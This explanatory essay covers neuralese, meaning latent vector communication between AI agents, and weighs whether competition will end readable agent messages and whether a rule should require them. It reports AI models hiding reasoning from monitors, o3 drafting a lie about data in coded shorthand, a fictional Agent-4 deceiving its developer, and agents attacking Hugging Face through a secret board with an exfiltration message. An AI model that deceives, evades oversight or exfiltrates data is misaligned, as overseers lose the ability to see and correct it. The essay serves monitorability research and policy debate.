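# Competitive Pressure Toward Neuralese and Proposed Rules for Readable Communication Between AI Agents

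## What neuralese is and where agents could use it

Neuralese is information that AI systems pass along as internal numbers instead of words, so people cannot read it the way they read text. A system can send it to another system or carry it from one step of its own reasoning to the next. Most of the concern is about AI agents, which are systems, usually running on a language model, that take a series of actions toward a goal, such as searching files, writing code or booking a flight.

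Developers often split a large job among several agents. One drafts a plan, another writes the code, and another checks it. The agents mostly exchange ordinary written messages, which anyone with access to the log can read. In *Beyond Tokens*, Liu (2026) surveys ways to replace those messages with numbers and acknowledges a drawback, since engineers use the written record for audits and debugging. Numbers could carry more information per step and save some computation. Researchers therefore disagree about whether competition will push developers to switch, and whether a rule should stop them.

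### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. Software splits each request into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of several thousand numbers that represents it. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. A layer is a block of arithmetic with two main parts: attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network that transforms each token's numbers separately. The list of numbers a layer outputs for a token is called a hidden state.

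After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts another pass, repeating until the answer is complete. Attention needs two lists of numbers, the key and the value, for every earlier token at every layer, so the system stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them on each pass.

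Suppose a planning agent writes a 300-token instruction for a coding agent. The planner needs about 300 forward passes to produce it. The software pastes the text into the coding agent's input, and the coding agent's model processes the same 300 tokens to build its own hidden states and cache. Liu counts the arithmetic on the two sides as equal, so generating and reading the message takes roughly twice the computation of generating it alone. It takes less than twice the time, because a model can process text it has received all at once.

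Text also limits how much information agents can send. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the next years of AI development, calculates that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6, bits. The 300-token instruction can therefore hold about 5,000 bits, while a single hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes up about 131,000 bits. However, a vector may hold far less useful information than its size allows. Experimenters report savings from sending numbers instead of text, but their hardware and baselines differ so much that Liu declines to rank the results.

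### Where the word comes from

"Neuralese" began as a name for messages between agents. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) suggested the term for the artificial language of small neural networks that learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors, or lists of numbers. In one of the paper's games, two cars have to cross an intersection without seeing each other. At each step, a car's network takes in the car's observations, its own memory and a vector from the other car, and outputs an action, an updated memory and a vector to send back. Training sent the error signal back through the message channel, so the networks developed a code that was not based on any human vocabulary. The cars could avoid a collision, but an onlooker could not tell whether the vectors reported exact positions or only indicated that a car was entering the crossing.

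They also tried to translate it. Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so they had no parallel texts to learn from. Their answer was to treat two messages as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Write β(z, b) for the probabilities a listener should assign to the sender's possible situations after receiving message z while observing b. The mismatch between a vector z and an English phrase z′ is then

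q(z, z′) = the average, over the contexts in which z occurs, of D_KL( β(z, b) ‖ β(z′, b) ),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they part. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the smallest q. Andreas and colleagues proved, for an idealised game with rewards between 0 and 1, that if q is at most D, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. They chose beliefs over behaviour as the standard on purpose: a translation that only has to make the listener act correctly can be false.

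The method needs a list of candidate phrases and a good model of the situations in which agents send messages. Both are manageable at a road crossing, but for an agent that reviews contracts or writes software, the list would be long and a good model would be hard to obtain.

Some researchers still use the word in this sense. In UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a "speaker" network sends a vector that describes a rule such as "blue", and a "listener" network uses it to sort objects. In AI safety debates, however, the word now mostly refers to reasoning that never becomes text. *AI 2027* helped spread that usage by describing a fictional company whose model gains "neuralese recurrence and memory".

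The change of meaning is hard to understand without knowing about a limit of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Inside a transformer, information flows from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but it cannot flow back down. To use the top layer's result as the starting point for more work, the model must first turn it into a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working toward an answer.

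Opaque recurrence removes that limit by feeding a model's internal state back through its layers without turning it into text. Quanta Magazine (2025) described one working example, Coconut, whose name is short for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut uses the final hidden state directly as the next input, where an ordinary model would pick a token. Its developers tested it against a version of GPT-2, which is small by present standards. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a press report that OpenAI uses a related technique in its Astra model.

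*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, uses a stricter definition that covers only reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence, with a cut-off at 10,000 heavy serial operations between readable points. One forward pass of Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers, involves about 470. On that definition, the cars of 2017 would not have been using neuralese. The broader definition is more useful for agents, because knowing that a short computation produced a vector doesn't help an overseer who cannot read it.

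### From plain English to bare vectors

Message formats range from easy to impossible to read. Suppose a testing agent has found that a shop's checkout page sends dates to the server in the wrong order, and a coding agent has to fix it.

| Format | What the coding agent receives | What a person can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | "Checkout fails on dates. The server expects the day first. Change the form and leave the server alone." | Everything |
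| Structured text | {"page": "checkout", "fault": "date_order", "expected": "DMY", "edit": "form"} | Everything, given the field names |
| Shorthand in ordinary tokens | "chk date flip dmy form only srv no" | A fair guess, at best |
| Shared key-value cache | The testing agent's keys and values, for each token at each layer | Nothing directly; the text behind the cache may survive |
| Hidden vectors | [0.41, −1.07, 0.02, …], for several thousand numbers | Nothing directly |

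Models' writing starts to become unreadable when they use shorthand. The best-known examples come from private reasoning, not from messages. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a line from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model, "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", written when the model was about to lie about scientific data. Careful readers can work out some of this shorthand. For example, "watchers" apparently means human overseers and "fudge" means sabotage. No one has worked out what other combinations mean.

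The essay attributes the drift to the lack of a listener. Human languages change slowly because children and trading partners have to understand them, while a chain of thought only has to work for the model that writes it. Messages between agents do have a listener, but if it is another copy of the same model, its understanding is a weak check on whether a person could follow. The essay also finds OpenAI's later models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, progressively easier to read, and takes this as a sign that the company corrected the drift.

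An agent that receives another agent's cache can continue as though it had already processed everything the sender had. Engineers often reuse caches only to save work, which Liu distinguishes from sending messages. If the cached text is a document that everyone can open, people can still read it. But the numbers stored for a passage also depend on what the sender processed before it, so the document alone does not show everything the receiver got.

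Hidden vectors need not correspond to any text. Some methods fall between words and hidden states, such as CIPHER, which Liu's survey describes as sending a weighted blend of embeddings. The blend can convey "probably form, possibly server" in one vector, where a written message would have to use one word or the other.

A rule would need a more precise test than "a fair guess". *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, mainly for private reasoning. It counts a point in the computation as readable if the model learned in pre-training to produce human-understandable tokens there, the output still consists only of such tokens, and nobody has altered the model to treat them as another kind of data. Plain text, code and JSON (the structured format in the table) pass. Hidden states fail, and so do sums of several embeddings, because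 a model never sees such input in ordinary text.

Shorthand also passes, even where later training has made it illegible in practice, so the formal border lies between shorthand and caches. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because it lets a developer judge a design before training it, without measuring how readable its output is.

### Messages and private reasoning

An agent's messages to other agents could become unreadable, and so could its own reasoning on the way to an answer. Discussions often conflate the two, but Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) distinguishes latent communication from latent reasoning, where "latent" means held in internal numbers instead of words.

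In the earlier example, a person oversees the planning agent and the coding agent. The planner might write out its reasoning in English, including the line "these tests are weak, so skip them", and then send the coder its key-value cache. The overseer could read the reasoning but not the message. Or the planner might run its internal state through its layers many times, write no chain of thought, and send one English sentence, "Skip the tests on this file." The overseer could then read the message but not the reason for it. A rule would have to cover both reasoning and messages to prevent both cases.

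Overseers need monitorability, which is how well someone can detect what a system is doing or intends from the material available for inspection. Readable words are only part of it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures for legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning that matters. The message "Skip the tests on this file" is legible but has almost no coverage, because it leaves out the reasoning behind the instruction. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that a chain of thought may show only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal numbers.

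Measures suited to reasoning can also miss communication between agents. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a system's opaque serial depth as the longest run of step-by-step computation it can do between two readable points. This measure suits reasoning well, but Redwood Research cautions that agents could share parts of their caches, and so communicate out of sight in a worrying way, while depth hardly rises. The likely reason is that sharing a cache lets more information pass between agents without making any single chain of computation much longer.

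Most research on monitorability concerns chains of thought, and it applies only partly to messages between agents. Korbak and colleagues expect hard reasoning to appear in text because a transformer has nowhere else to keep long intermediate results. Agents have no comparable need to communicate in text, since two copies of one model can exchange caches if the developer's software allows it.

To exchange latent messages, the sender and receiver must share a model or have some method of aligning their internal numbers, and the developer needs access to both agents' internals. Liu expects such messages to be useful when, in addition, the agents work closely together, no user needs to see the exchange and speed matters. A team of agents inside one company fits these conditions much better than two agents from rival firms that meet over the internet. Agents could also use neuralese in shared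 memory. In *AI 2027*, agents that do the same type of job draw on a common memory bank made of vectors, where older systems kept written notes. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in latents, store shared memories as latents or receive parts of each other's caches.

### Four positions

Some forecasts, including *AI 2027*, predict that competition will push developers to adopt neuralese once it improves capability or cost enough. Others expect agents to keep writing text even without a rule, because developers can train text-based models far more efficiently and because they and their customers want output they can debug. Supporters of a rule want developers, protocol bodies or governments to commit to readable messages now, before an opaque alternative becomes hard to refuse. Sceptics reply that such a rule would protect too little, since agents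 can hide intentions in ordinary-looking text. *What is neuralese?* collects replies from OpenAI's defenders, some of whom also doubt that readable chains of thought can be a long-term safeguard.

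## The forecast that competition will push agents off natural language

The forecast rests on incentives, so it could come true even if no developer wants agents that people cannot read. It makes four claims, each relying on the one before:

1. Text is a narrow channel, and agents that write to each other lose much of what they have worked out.
2. Agents with a wider channel cost less to run or do better work.
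3. A developer who switches to the wider channel gains ground.
4. Rivals then have to switch as well, or they fall behind.

Hashim reports a version of this forecast in which competition pushes companies to train models for performance, even if that makes their private chain of thought harder to read. Most published arguments also concern private reasoning, and only some of them apply to messages between agents.

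### What AI 2027 expects

The best-known version of this forecast is in *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with four co-authors as a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, thousands of copies of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model are doing AI research, and they help the company give its next model, Agent-3, a "higher-bandwidth thought process" in addition to its written scratchpad. *AI 2027* compares a model without this to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing notes to know what is going on.

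*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, reported that its authors knew of no leading company that had built neuralese into its best models. They guessed that the performance gain was still too small to make up for less efficient training, and forecast that the trade-off would look much better by April 2027.

*AI 2027* covers communication between agents in less detail, mostly through the shared vector memory described earlier. OpenBrain also trains Agent-3 on research problems that a thousand copies must solve together. In the ending where the race continues, 400,000 copies of a later model, "linked by a global memory bank", work as "a near-perfect hive mind". Older models cannot supervise newer ones by reading their neuralese, because Agent-4's neuralese is as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people.

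Agents in *AI 2027* still write messages, though. In the scenario's other ending, the safety team uses weaker models to search the company's whole Slack for lies told by copies of Agent-4. The scenario therefore forecasts latent reasoning and latent shared memory, but it only indirectly supports the idea that agents will stop writing to each other.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe other routes to a similar result. Developers might train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English and hard for people to interpret. They might also train English chains of thought to look nice, and the models might learn to pass each other hidden meanings in messages that "look benign to monitors". The authors acknowledge that the first AI systems to automate AI research may still reason in mostly honest English, which would make their story much more optimistic.

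The story's dates are uncertain. The authors later explained that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they changed their median estimate for a superhuman coder to a year and a half later. Automated researchers are partly responsible for the neuralese breakthrough in the story, so a delay in building them would probably delay neuralese too.

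### How much more a vector can hold

The claim that text is narrow starts from the 16.6 bits that a token can carry at most. *AI 2027* assumes that models store their internal numbers at 16 bits each, half the size used in the earlier example of a hidden state. A vector of 4,096 such numbers holds

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

and 65,536 ÷ 16.6 is roughly 3,900. The scenario's own figure is a more cautious "over 1,000 times more information". Each number in the vector has about as much room as a whole token, so the ratio is close to the vector's length. One vector has room for 13 of the planning agent's 300-token instructions.

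However, both numbers in the ratio are upper limits. A token carries 16.6 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Most words in ordinary writing are fairly predictable, so text carries even less. The vector's limit is much further from practice, because it assumes that every possible setting of all 4,096 numbers would mean something different to the receiver. Engineers often round a model's internal numbers to 8 bits or fewer with little loss, which suggests that much of the vector's capacity is unused.

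The size of a model's vectors can be a misleading measure of how much information a message carries. When the coding agent reads the 300-token instruction, its model computes 300 vectors at every layer, or nearly 20 million bits per layer. But the instruction contributes at most 5,000 bits to all these vectors. The rest comes from the agent's own computation, based on information it already had.

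Arike raises a related objection in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. Tokens may divide the space of internal states into the categories that matter, in which case the discarded information was superfluous. Forcing everything through a token might even help, since the early layers of the next pass can specialise in processing words instead of sorting through what the last pass left over. Following the researcher Eric Drexler, Arike still finds it strange that the best language for machines that can use vectors would consist of tokens for "mouth noises". This argument rests on plausibility and doesn't measure how much of the lost information was useful.

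That probably depends on the task. Suppose the testing agent from the earlier example tells the coding agent to change the checkout form and leave the server alone. The testing agent's internal state may also reflect how sure it was and which other files looked suspicious. The coding agent doesn't need this information if the form was at fault, but if the fault was somewhere else, it has to repeat part of the search. The testing agent could have written all of it down, but that would have taken more tokens, and it might not have known which details would matter. A wider channel therefore helps most when agents work closely on problems whose important details are hard to predict.

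### Why English may suit agents badly

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that text causes errors as well as delays. They represent agent A's internal state as a high-dimensional vector h_A. To write a message, A uses a function f to turn this state into a string of tokens, l = f(h_A). Agent B reads l and reconstructs a state ĥ_B from it. Many states lead to the same sentence, so B cannot recover the original exactly. For example, a testing agent that is certain the form is at fault and one that only suspects it could both write "Change the form."

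Zhou and colleagues then add up the errors over a conversation of T steps:

L_cascade = Σₜ E_j ‖ h_t⁽ʲ⁾ − ĥ_t⁽ʲ⁾ ‖², for t = 1 to T,

where h_t⁽ʲ⁾ is agent j's state at step t, ĥ_t⁽ʲ⁾ is the state recovered from its message, and E_j is the average over agents. They conclude that this sum cannot fall to zero while agents communicate in ordinary language, however well someone words the prompts.

The conclusion follows from their assumptions, but it is of little use for predicting whether a team will do its job. The sum counts every difference between the two states, including those that don't affect the task. A coding agent doesn't need to match the testing agent's state, and its different role is a reason for it not to. Adding up errors also doesn't show that misunderstandings grow, because agents can correct them by asking questions. The formula also assumes that both states belong to the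 same space, so it doesn't straightforwardly apply to agents running on different models.

As evidence of the problem, Zhou and colleagues cite studies of agents that write to each other. In one, agents reported completing tasks they had not carried out. In others, agents lost track of the plan over a long conversation, confused their roles, or got stuck in loops of confirmation and explanation. Vectors would not obviously fix all of these failures, since an agent that wrongly believes it has finished a task can send that belief as a vector too. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the problem to training, because a model that learns to predict the next token in a single stream of text gets no built-in way to track who is speaking or which task belongs to whom. They propose a new kind of model, built for teamwork, that sends states, plans and intentions as arrays of numbers.

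They also complain that English is ambiguous and wordy, but readable formats can fix much of that. Zhou and colleagues mention two older languages for software agents, KQML and ACL, which defined what each type of message meant, when an agent could send it and what effect to expect. A person who knows the definitions can read such messages. Since stricter text can reduce ambiguity, only the loss of detail from the internal state is a reason to give up text altogether.

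Zhou and colleagues concede that ordinary language has "irreplaceable advantages" for people who need to interpret or debug a system. They would like to keep it as a separate interface, with a reliable way to turn internal states into readable explanations. That would require solving a translation problem that Andreas and colleagues solved only for small games.

### What training would have to deliver

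Lost information is one of six arguments Arike gives for a transition to neuralese. Two others concern what an ideal training process would produce. A model that can loop its internal state can do everything a model with a written chain of thought can do, and can skip the writing whenever that is more efficient. The same holds for a team of agents that can send either text or vectors, since it can always fall back on text. But both arguments hold only in the limit of ideal training, and they leave out the resources needed to train a model that uses both options well.

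The other argument is about stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights (its learned numbers) during training. Arike's intuition is that it will favour putting a good reasoning method directly into the weights over teaching the model to write out reasoning steps as tokens, because the weights offer far more ways to combine steps. This applies only if the model has enough capacity to represent all the steps in a single pass.

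Arike's fourth argument compares models with people. Albert Einstein described his thinking as a play of signs and images in which words seemed to have no role, and some people report having no inner monologue. A 2015 study found no correlation between impaired inner speech and executive function or attention, although it had only 11 patients and tested inner speech through silent rhyming. Arike calls the evidence weak, and it has even less bearing on messages between agents. Agents that share a model can exchange internal states directly, whereas people who think without words still have to use words with each other.

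His other two arguments are about trends, and they address the obstacle that Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought had held neuralese back, which is that it makes pre-training inefficient. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of existing text. The training software already has every word of a sentence such as "The server expects the day first", so the model can practise predicting them all at once. If each step also depended on a vector from the step before, the model would have to finish "server" before starting "expects", and chips built for parallel calculation would be idle much of the time.

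Post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, is less affected by this. In much of post-training, the model generates a whole answer, one token at a time, and the answer is then scored. Arike writes that AI companies until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, while xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts. If post-training keeps growing, the waste in pre-training will become a smaller share of total training computation, and *AI 2027* bases its April 2027 date partly on this shift.

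Researchers are also looking for ways around the problem. Arike counts at least ten papers within a year on models that loop their internal states. One method sends the training signal back through only the last few loops, which makes training more stable and reduces the compute it needs. Another, used for the Coconut model described earlier, converts an ordinary transformer into a looping model. Neither produced impressive test scores, and nobody had scaled either up to a large model when Arike wrote.

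A more recent example is BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway that works through problems in a latent workspace without writing out its steps. *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos* (Piacente, 2026) reports that it has only 150 million parameters, against hundreds of billions in leading models. It solved 29.5% of the 400 evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring the rule behind a few coloured grids, with two attempts per task. Pathway put the cost at $0.00070 per task. The model did well on fairly simple visual changes and unevenly elsewhere. The result supports the claim that latent reasoning can be cheap, but the figures are the company's own and cover one kind of puzzle, and BDH-CQ is a single model rather than a team of agents.

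In Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains why large models still write down their reasoning. They learned to think in text partly by reading people who were thinking in text, and developers do not yet know how to train them to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Looping also uses computation. With a fixed amount of computation, a model that loops more between tokens can produce fewer of them, so beyond some point more looping is not worthwhile.

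The obstacle in pre-training applies to models that loop, but it does not apply in the same way to messages between agents. Copies of an ordinary transformer can exchange caches without any change to their pre-training, although the receiving agent may need extra training to use them well. Competition could therefore lead agents to stop using text in messages before they stop using it in reasoning, at least among agents that run on the same model.

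### Whether rivals would have to follow

If a wider channel does help, the developer could run more agents on the same chips or get more work out of each one. Hashim makes a commercial case for looped models, which can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. In *AI 2027*, the benefit compounds because OpenBrain uses its agents to do AI research. Better agents speed up work on the next generation, so a modest lead can grow.

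*AI 2027* illustrates how a company could lose its lead by returning to readable reasoning. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, it discovers Agent-4 has been deceiving it and builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, while Safer-1 manages about 20-fold. OpenBrain had been two months ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival, and loses that lead. DeepCent suspects its own model has the same fault, but it has "no way to slow down without falling further behind".

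The gap between 70 and 20 can't be attributed to neuralese alone, because three other design choices could each slow Safer-1 down. OpenBrain builds it on the pre-training of the older Agent-2, has other software paraphrase its thoughts to break up hidden codes, and uses separate copies to make, explain and carry out large plans. AI 2027 also describes its research multipliers as highly uncertain.

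In the story, OpenBrain recovers because the US president shuts down the leading AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. By January 2028, its next readable model roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October. A company without that kind of help would have to absorb the delay itself, which is the situation the forecast describes.

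The scenario also suggests why a developer couldn't keep the advantage to itself for long. Many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and DeepCent learns Agent-3's design through a spy. Customers' preference for readable output wouldn't necessarily stop the switch, since only OpenBrain's own researchers use Agent-3 at first.

Arike doubts that AI companies would keep reasoning visible for long if neuralese models turned out to be much more capable. He takes some hope from the joint statement by Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at several of those companies. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argued that every company would adopt a real breakthrough once it had reduced the immediate behavioural problems "to the usual level", despite the longer-term risks. He cited Anthropic, which surprised some people by starting to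 build frontier models. Arike agreed, but replied that it is still worth asking whether and when neuralese will make models meaningfully more capable.

The pressure on rivals depends on the size of the gain. A company that refuses to switch could lose its place in the market if the gain is large, but it can make up a small difference with more chips or better data. Alexander asked Fable, an Anthropic model, how much a developer gains by doubling a model's depth through looping. Its estimate was about 0.03 of a generation, where one generation is a step like that from GPT-4 to GPT-5, against about 0.25 for doubling the number of real layers. These figures are a chatbot's guesses, and they concern depth of reasoning, not what agents would gain from a wider channel between them.

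### When forecasters expect it

The most direct attempt to predict when the change will happen is a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025), the median forecast was 19 June 2027. Half of the probability lay between 18 September 2026 and 11 September 2028, and 10.2% lay after the start of 2030.

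Only 13 people had contributed, too few to give the median much weight. The *AI 2027* scenario may also have influenced their forecasts. The question opened two months after *AI 2027* appeared and uses its phrase "neuralese recurrence", and the median is within weeks of the month when OpenBrain, in the scenario, releases a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. OpenAI's Astra reportedly loops some of its layers, but whether it would count depends on how much looping the question requires, and OpenAI denies that Astra is a neuralese model.

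Arike cites two prediction markets. When he wrote, one gave a 47% chance that early transformative AI systems would mainly use text, and the other gave a 91% chance that the best language models would still be transformer-based by 2026. He was slightly more confident than either market that developers would stay with transformers. None of these forecasts covers messages between agents, so ordinary transformers could start exchanging caches without affecting whether any of the forecasts comes true.

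## The view that agents will keep writing text without a rule

Competition will push agents off text only if the benefits of the alternative outweigh the drawbacks of adopting it. Some researchers doubt that they do, and expect developers to keep agents in text for commercial reasons. The fullest list of those reasons is the seven arguments against a transition in Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which also gives six in favour. Arike wrote in 2025 about private reasoning, so not all seven apply to messages between agents. Developers also have reasons to stay with text that are specific to messages.

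### The cost of leaving text

Language models learn from huge amounts of writing, and the reasoning in that writing is in words. Arike, who credits the idea to James Chua, describes natural language as a strong local optimum for a model's thinking, meaning that it beats similar alternatives even if a better one exists further off. A developer who wanted a model to reason in vectors would have no existing examples of vector reasoning to train it on, and would have to retrain a model that already thinks in words. That retraining could cost more than the new model saves.

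Latent messages face a similar obstacle. A testing agent knows how to report a fault because people have written many fault reports, but there is no comparable collection of hidden vectors that experts have sent each other. However, this obstacle is much lower for agents that run on the same model. Of the 18 methods for latent messages that Liu surveys, 12 assume that the sender and receiver share a model and do not try to translate between them.

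Arike adds that a useful model has to produce emails, essays and code anyway. A model whose internal concepts are close to words gains little by dropping text, while one whose concepts are far from words has to do extra work to translate them each time it answers. But in a team of ten agents, only the one that reports to the customer has to do that work.

Words may also be more reliable than vectors. A reader can still recognize a slightly garbled word, whereas a small error in a vector can carry over into the next step and grow. A recurrent network might have to learn its own word-like units to stay accurate, and it would then gain less from switching away from text. Arike offers this as a possibility and gives no measurements to support it.

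He also counts the failure of past attempts as evidence. Researchers have known for 30 years that recurrence makes the training signal unstable as it passes back through many steps, so he reasons that if an easy fix existed, someone would have found it by now. A new design would also start without the tools built around transformers, such as the software that runs a coding agent, so it would need a large advantage before an AI company switched to it.

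### Why recurrence slows training

A developer could avoid retraining by building a recurrent model from the start and training it on the same text as everyone else. Arike objects that this brings back the pre-training problem, in which each step has to wait for the one before. A recurrent model carries a state from token to token:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the token at position t, h_t is the state after the model has read it, and g is the calculation the network performs. A transformer can train on a 256-token passage in one forward pass, while this model needs 256 stages in a row, however many chips the developer owns. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) estimates that training a modern language model on a trillion tokens with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, would take years instead of weeks.

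The difficulty arises when g is nonlinear. If g only multiplied the old state by a fixed matrix A and added the new token, two steps would give

h_2 = A(A h_0 + x_1) + x_2 = A² h_0 + A x_1 + x_2,

and the chips could work out the three terms separately and add them up. A nonlinear g can do more with the state, but it doesn't split up like this.

Researchers have found partial ways around the problem. One is to guess all the states in a passage at once and then repeatedly correct the whole set. *ParaTTT* (2026) explains that each correction is a linear problem, so chips can share the work. *ParaRNN* (2025) uses this approach to train recurrent models with 7 billion parameters and reports results competitive with transformers. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) presents a method that never runs the network step by step during training.

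These shortcuts lose some of the benefit. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) compared training with exact recurrence to training with a shortcut that reduced the 256 dependent stages to 3, using models of 8 and 12 layers. The shortcut kept about three-quarters of exact recurrence's improvement over an ordinary transformer, and a slower version kept about 88%.

Recurrent models may also make up for some of their slower training when they are used. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), recurrent models trained on about a billion tokens did best with 2 or 4 layers, while non-recurrent models kept improving up to 16 or 32. The two kinds predicted text about equally well for a similar amount of computation. A model with fewer layers performs fewer sequential steps per token, so it could answer faster. These models are small by current standards, but the results suggest that the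 parallelism argument is getting weaker.

Another of Arike's arguments about speed applies to any model that does more steps in sequence. Developers rarely let a training run last longer than six months, because they want to use the newest chips and methods. If one batch of training data takes 10 seconds, six months is enough for about 1.6 million batches. Doubling the sequential steps would double the time per batch and leave room for only 800,000. Developers can make each batch larger to compensate, but past a certain size the extra data adds little, so the deeper model would have to learn more from less data.

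Neither argument does much to keep messages readable, since agents can exchange caches while running on ordinary transformers.

### What a readable record is worth

Arike expects AI companies and their customers to value reasoning they can read. A customer can see why a model ignored an instruction and reword the prompt. Companies use readable output to catch misuse, as Anthropic does with its constitutional classifiers, filters that monitor what a model writes. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains models on written reasoning. A commenter on Arike's essay thought that reading chains of thought also helps researchers find a model's weaknesses and design training to fix them. Another suggested that a model could insert a correction into its own written reasoning, continue from there, and train on the new version if it gave a better answer. This would be harder with vectors.

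Readable messages help a developer find out which agent in a team made a mistake. Suppose the coding agent changes the server instead of the checkout form. If the testing agent's message in the log is "Change the form and leave the server alone", the developer knows that the coding agent misread or ignored it. If the message is a vector, the developer can't easily tell whether the testing agent sent the wrong instruction. Liu also warns that stale or malicious numbers can affect an agent's later work without leaving a readable trace.

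Readable reasoning helped investigators after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Peter Wildeford, a policy director at the AI Policy Network, said investigators had few other ways to piece together what happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*). He was talking about chains of thought, but readable messages between agents could help in the same way.

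Companies also have commercial reasons to hide reasoning. Kahn reports that many business customers are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models, and that hidden reasoning makes it harder for a rival to train a cheaper model on the output. Developers can also log what their agents did, including every file they changed, without keeping the messages readable, though such a log would often show the damage without the reason for it.

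Users and courts may want a record too. If one firm's purchasing agent agrees on a price with another firm's sales agent, both firms will want proof of what the agents agreed. That is a good reason to put the agreement in writing, but it doesn't require either firm to keep messages among its own agents readable. We can only guess how strongly customers or judges would insist on more. Arike himself thinks efficiency will probably decide whether reasoning stays readable.

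### Agents from one company and from many

The strongest argument specific to messages is that models' internal representations may be incompatible. Two models may store different numbers of values per token, and even when the numbers match, the same position can represent something different in each. Liu therefore recommends text for communication between organisations.

Developers can train a translator for a pair of models, but connecting ten models this way would require 90 one-way translators (10 × 9). With a shared format, each model would need only one translator into the format and one out of it, or 20 in total. Liu leaves open whether such a format could work with models its designers had never seen. Even a working translator might need retraining whenever a company updated its model, whereas all of these models already read English.

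The distance between agents matters as well. Liu gives a condition for when sending numbers saves time:

t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject,

where S is the size of the data and B is the speed of the connection. The other terms on the right are the time needed to set up the transfer, align the two models and insert the numbers into the receiver. Suppose a testing agent has read 20,000 tokens of code, and its model has 32 layers that each store 4,096 numbers for a key and 4,096 for a value, at 2 bytes per number. The cache is then

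20,000 × 32 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 10.5 gigabytes.

Sending the cache takes about a tenth of a second between neighbouring chips that transfer 100 gigabytes a second, but about 84 seconds over a one-gigabit internet connection. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second can finish a 300-token message in 6 seconds. Even if engineers made the cache several times smaller, it would still arrive later than the message over that connection.

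Companies also have to trust each other's agents. Liu advises treating vectors from outside as untrusted data, because a sender with valid credentials can still send something harmful, and a model's internal numbers can leak private information. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about as their humans had a dinner party* describes 14 agents that talked in an online chatroom while their owners, who were tech founders and investors, ate in New York. The organiser, Dorothy Chang, limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and allowed agents to share only information their owners had cleared. Because the agents wrote in English, owners could check the transcript for information they had not cleared.

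These reasons to keep using text don't apply inside a single company. A developer running thousands of copies of one model on its own chips needs no translators, has fast connections and controls both ends of every exchange. The need for compatibility could also weaken between companies. If two firms rent their agents from the same supplier, the agents may run on the same model, and the supplier could link them directly if both customers agreed.

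OpenAI's agents communicated in text during the Hugging Face attack, although they all belonged to one company. They had set up a secret message board, where text was the obvious thing to post, so this is weak evidence of what they would have done with a latent channel. Their text was also hard to follow, so staying with text doesn't guarantee that people will be able to read it. One agent posted "please_HOLD_swarm_I_prepare_safe_exfil_reply_zz_MAILBOX_JAN183411", which OpenAI translated as a request to pause while it prepared to copy the data out. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication changes within groups of agents.

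### After Astra

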